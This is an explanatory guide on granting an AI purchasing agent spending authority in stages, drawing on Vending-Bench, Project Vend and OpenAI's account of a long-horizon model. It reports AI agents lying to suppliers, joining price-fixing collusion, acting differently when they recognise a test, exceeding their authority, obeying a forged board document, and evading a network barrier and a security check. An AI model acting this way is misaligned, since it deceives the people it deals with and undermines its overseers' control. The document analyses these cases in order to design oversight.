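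The retailer should move the agent through stages and write down what each stage requires before the agent starts, because once the results arrive, somebody will want them to be good enough.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it needs to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Spend invented money in a copy of the retailer's systems | Twenty simulated months with no forbidden action and no deliberate falsehood |
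| Proposals | Draft orders and pages while people go on deciding | 500 proposals, with an error rate no higher than the buyers' |
| Small live budget | Spend $500 a day with listed suppliers, at most $100 a payment, and publish 10 pages a day | Four weeks in which people check everything afterwards and find no serious error |
| Wider budget | Spend $2,000 a day for two weeks, $5,000 for one week, then $10,000 | Clean samples, and bank statements that match the log |

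In the second stage, the buyers have to decide before they see the agent's proposals, or they may copy them. A disagreement doesn't show who was wrong. Suppose the agent and the buyers differ on 40 of the 500 orders, and a senior buyer judges those 40 without knowing which choices are the agent's. She finds the agent wrong on 20, the buyers wrong on 15 and both wrong on 5. The agent's error rate is at least 5 percent and the buyers' at least 4 percent, since both may have made the same mistakes on the other 460. The agent stays in the second stage, and the retailer has learned how often its own buyers make mistakes, which it may never have measured.

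Each row of the decision matrix moves separately. The agent can reorder tape on a full budget while it still only proposes buying guides.

### Simulated shops

*Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, is the best-known simulation of an agent with a budget. It gives a model $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The model's score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over several runs.

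Scores have risen quickly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 beat its rivals with just over $8,000. By mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached $16,484 and GPT-6 Astra $15,515, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times the best score, though this figure does not come from a person playing.

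A model's bank balance doesn't show how it earned the money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda, then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the false price, which appears in the accounts only as a cheaper soda. The model's instructions said that only its bank balance would count, so its goal gave it no reason to be honest. The retailer would have to answer for such an email, and its purchasing system can catch some of them by comparing the prices the agent quotes to suppliers with the prices it has actually paid.

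#### Models that recognise the test

A simulation is also weaker evidence if the model recognizes it as one. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized this benchmark from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question, and its orders were too small to get the wholesale discounts. It finished twelfth with $9,628. According to 新智元, Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to caution.

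In another test, the same awareness made the model look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task on which it often cheated, and in some runs added a sentence saying that the task measured how agents behave. With that sentence, the share of runs with cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, compared with a drop from 57 to 53 percent for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

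Anthropic found something similar in a related model, Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts from its automated audits, the model's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much.

A simulation can make an agent look more timid or more honest than it is. If the retailer's agent pays a forged invoice in the simulation, the retailer has good reason not to move it to the next stage. If the agent refuses the invoice, the retailer has a reason to try the next stage, but not to skip it.

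### Shops with real goods and customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which staff called Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves and posed as the wholesaler. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money, most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them below cost.

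Some of Claudius's failures were procedural, because it skipped a step that would have given it the right answer. In other cases it had the facts but used poor judgement.

| What happened | Kind of failure | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| It quoted prices for metal cubes without research | Procedure | A compulsory look at the cost before any quote |
| It told customers to pay into an account that it had made up | Procedure | Ordinary code that fills in the account |
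| It let an offer of $100 go by for drinks that cost $15 | Judgement | A person who reads large offers |
| It sold cola for $3 next to a fridge where the same cola was free, even after a customer pointed this out | Judgement | A person who drops products that don't sell |
| It announced an end to discount codes and was offering them again within days | Both | A checkout that refuses the codes |

How the retailer should respond to an error depends on its cause. A missing step can be fixed and tested again within days. If the agent had everything it needed and still chose badly, adding to its instructions may not help, and the retailer should take that kind of decision away from it until a better model is available.

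Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent, Claudius, ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London. In this phase, Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and had better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among its most effective changes, but it made several changes at once, and staff had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for discounts, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

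Claudius still showed bad judgement with the checks in place. It was ready to agree on a fixed price for a January delivery of onions, a kind of contract banned by a 1958 US law. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security guard, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. A person stepped in both times. Claudius also never had access to a payment screen, so a human checked every purchase. Even the successful phase was somewhere between the retailer's proposal stage and its stage with a small live budget.

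#### What an AI supervisor added

In the second phase Claudius also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Cash approved roughly 89 percent of requests to go easy on a customer and refused more than a hundred. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

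Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, shared many of its blind spots, and also liked the onion contract. It made an arithmetic error in one message, putting the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. A checkout that refused any price below cost would have helped the shop more than a manager that could be persuaded to change its decisions.

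In December 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters were allowed to attack a similar pair of agents in their newsroom. The shop started with $1,000, and its agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business, Futurism recounts. The agent playing chief executive received an official-looking board document suspending its approval powers and stopping all for-profit sales. It complied, and everything in the shop became free. Having a second agent didn't protect the shop here, because that agent had no independent way to check who the board was.

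A different kind of second agent helped Anthropic's shop more. It designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit, and left Claudius to sell food and drinks. Anthropic attributes this agent's success partly to the clear split between the two jobs.

#### The shops of 2026

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported in June that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. Andon Labs now has a shop with human employees and a three-year lease, and a cafe in Sweden. With a lease and a payroll, a bad month costs more than some unsold stock, and switching off the agent doesn't end either commitment.

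These shops are real, but people still monitor them. Andon Labs reported in *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it could still check almost every customer interaction by hand because its network of machines was small. It couldn't read all the agents' reasoning and messages to each other, so it used other AI agents to look for problems. A retailer that copies the shop without human monitoring will be operating it under different conditions.

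### Small payments and large ones

Suppose that in four weeks on the small live budget, the agent has made 280 payments of about $50, all of them sound. Its error rate on such payments is probably below about 1 percent, but the finance director still knows little about how it would handle a $5,000 payment.

Large payments mostly involve a different kind of decision from small ones. With $50, the agent might reorder tape at a listed price, while spending $5,000 may involve a deposit, some bargaining and a contract. Large payments also attract more fraud. Hardly anyone forges an invoice for $50, and a patient fraudster may deliver several small orders honestly to win a large one. Errors on large payments also lose more money even at the same error rate. If 1 percent of payments were lost, the average loss would be 50 cents on a $50 payment and $50 on a $5,000 payment.

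The retailer's formula for approvals shows how much evidence it would need before it let such payments through without a person. A review that costs $12 and catches 60 percent of errors is worth having on a $5,000 payment unless the share of wrong payments is below

$12 / (0.6 × $5,000) = 0.4 percent.

The retailer needs about 750 payments of this size without an error to show that the rate is that low, which takes more than seven years at two payments a week. Reviewing those two payments costs $24 a week, so the retailer should keep reviewing them even if the agent's record with packing tape keeps improving.

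### When the model or the instructions change

An agent's record comes from a particular model with particular instructions, and the vendor can replace the model overnight. Andon Labs has seen agents' conduct both improve and worsen when the model changed. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it lied to suppliers and made less money. GPT-6 Astra never lied, but GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie, and it also kept goods it had never paid for.

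The retailer's vendor might have a good reason to switch from Astra to GPT-6 Sol. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. Sol earns 93 percent as much, so the switch might hardly show in the sales figures.

Changing an agent's instructions can affect its behavior as much as changing its model. Anthropic found that firmer prompts helped stop its agent Claudius from granting unwise discounts, and stopped Claudius and its manager from chatting all night about eternal transcendence. Adding a few sentences to a prompt can presumably create such habits too.

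This doesn't make the old record worthless. Say the old model got 0.2 percent of payments wrong, and the finance director sees a 20 percent chance that the new one gets 5 percent wrong. Her expected error rate rises to about 1.2 percent, six times what it was. If people then check 50 payments by the new model and all are sound, the chance that she has the bad version falls to

0.2 × 0.95^50 / (0.2 × 0.95^50 + 0.8 × 0.998^50),

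or about 2 percent. At ten payments a day, that takes five days. But 50 payments won't reveal a fault that occurs once in a thousand, or only when a supplier asks for a deposit, so the new version should also go back through the simulation with its forged invoices and bankrupt suppliers.

### How OpenAI withdrew access and gave it back

AI laboratories face the same decision about their own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group inside the company was using. It often kept looking for a way past restrictions that had usually stopped earlier models. In one task, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the instructions for a public contest asked for entries on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a way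 around the barrier meant to keep it off the internet, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it.

In another case, the model disguised its actions to get past a security check while looking for other systems' private answers. Each step could look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused the model's use inside the company. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole run instead of single actions and can pause the run until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and it restored limited access. When it published its account in July, it had seen no serious evasion in the several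 weeks since.

The order of these steps is worth copying, but the evidence for the last one is weak. OpenAI graded its own work, gives no detection rate, and has only several weeks of limited use to draw on. It also rated every miss low in severity, including a command that would have shut down every program the model had the power to stop. Nothing happened because the command timed out. The retailer should grade such near misses by what the agent tried to do, since the command might work next time.

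Restoring one model's access did not settle what access the next one should have. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Good answers don't make up for that kind of failure, because any limit that isn't technically enforced works only if the agent respects it.

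### How fast to go

The marketing manager has a fair case for moving faster. People make mistakes too, and while the agent's budget stays small, slower and perhaps more careless humans do the buying. Anthropic similarly argued about Claudius that an AI doesn't have to be perfect, only competitive with people at a lower cost.

Suppose that on its full budget the agent saves the retailer $200 a day. Holding it at $5,000 a day instead of $10,000 then costs $100 a day. In return, a fault that runs all weekend can waste only $6,000 before it reaches the sign-off limit, instead of $12,000. If *q* is the chance that such a fault appears during the stage, and IT can then fix it for good, the stage is worth its cost when

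*q* × $6,000 > $100 × (days in the stage).

One week is worth it only if *q* is above 12 percent, which seems plausible for an agent that has never handled more than $2,000 a day. Four weeks are worth it only if *q* is above 47 percent, which seems far too high for an agent that has come this far. In the first live stage, four weeks at $500 a day cost about $5,300 in lost savings and reduce the possible loss by $11,400, so the threshold is also 47 percent. That may be about right for an agent that has never spent real money, given how the first office shop went, so the early stages deserve more time than the late ones.

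Hard limits also let the retailer widen the agent's authority sooner, because waiting for more evidence has less benefit when the worst possible loss is smaller.

Average error rates, however, make the agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes for 49 days, then gets all 200 payments wrong on the 50th because a supplier has changed the layout of its price list. Its error rate is 2 percent, the same as that of a clerk who makes four scattered mistakes a day. After day 49 it has made 9,800 correct payments, and the sampling arithmetic would put its error rate below about 0.03 percent. That arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which is more realistic for a clerk than for software. It is safer to count days, and 49 good days show only that the chance of a bad day is below about 6 percent.

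A stage must also last long enough for errors to appear, which takes days for a reorder but months for a renewing contract. The product safety manager must still approve pages that state weight limits, whatever the agent's record.

### The retailer's rule

The internal auditor compiles the evidence for the finance director and the product safety manager, who set the limits. They raise one limit at a time, because if they doubled the budget and added new suppliers in the same week, they couldn't tell which change had caused a problem.

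Cuts take effect at once, and the purchasing system makes them automatically when it can detect the event.

| Event | What happens at once | The way back |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to get round a control, even if it fails | Full stop | All four stages, with a new test based on the incident |
| It tells a supplier or customer something that its own records contradict | It may only propose messages and orders | A person finds 50 proposed messages in a row truthful |
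| The vendor changes the model, or IT changes the instructions | Small live budget | The simulation, then 50 sound payments |
| It gets a new tool or a new kind of purchase | It may only propose that kind of action | The usual stages for that decision |
| Random samples show more than 2 percent of payments or pages in error | The limits are half of what they were | Two clean weeks |
| Finance can't explain a payment within two days | The limits are half of what they were | An explanation |

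An agent that asks to pay $1,200 and is refused has done nothing wrong. If it then sends the same supplier two payments of $600, it is trying to get around the limit, and that belongs in the first row.

Applying the third row to every edit would be a nuisance, because correcting a phone number would set the retailer back a week. IT and the finance director can agree in advance on a short list of exempt edits, such as changes to contact details and opening hours. The row still applies to any edit that affects goals, prices, suppliers or how the agent deals with customers.

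When the 90-day mandate expires, the agent goes back to making proposals unless the finance director signs again. Before signing, she should check how much of its authority the agent has used. If it has never spent more than $6,000 in a day, the new mandate can set the daily limit at $6,000.
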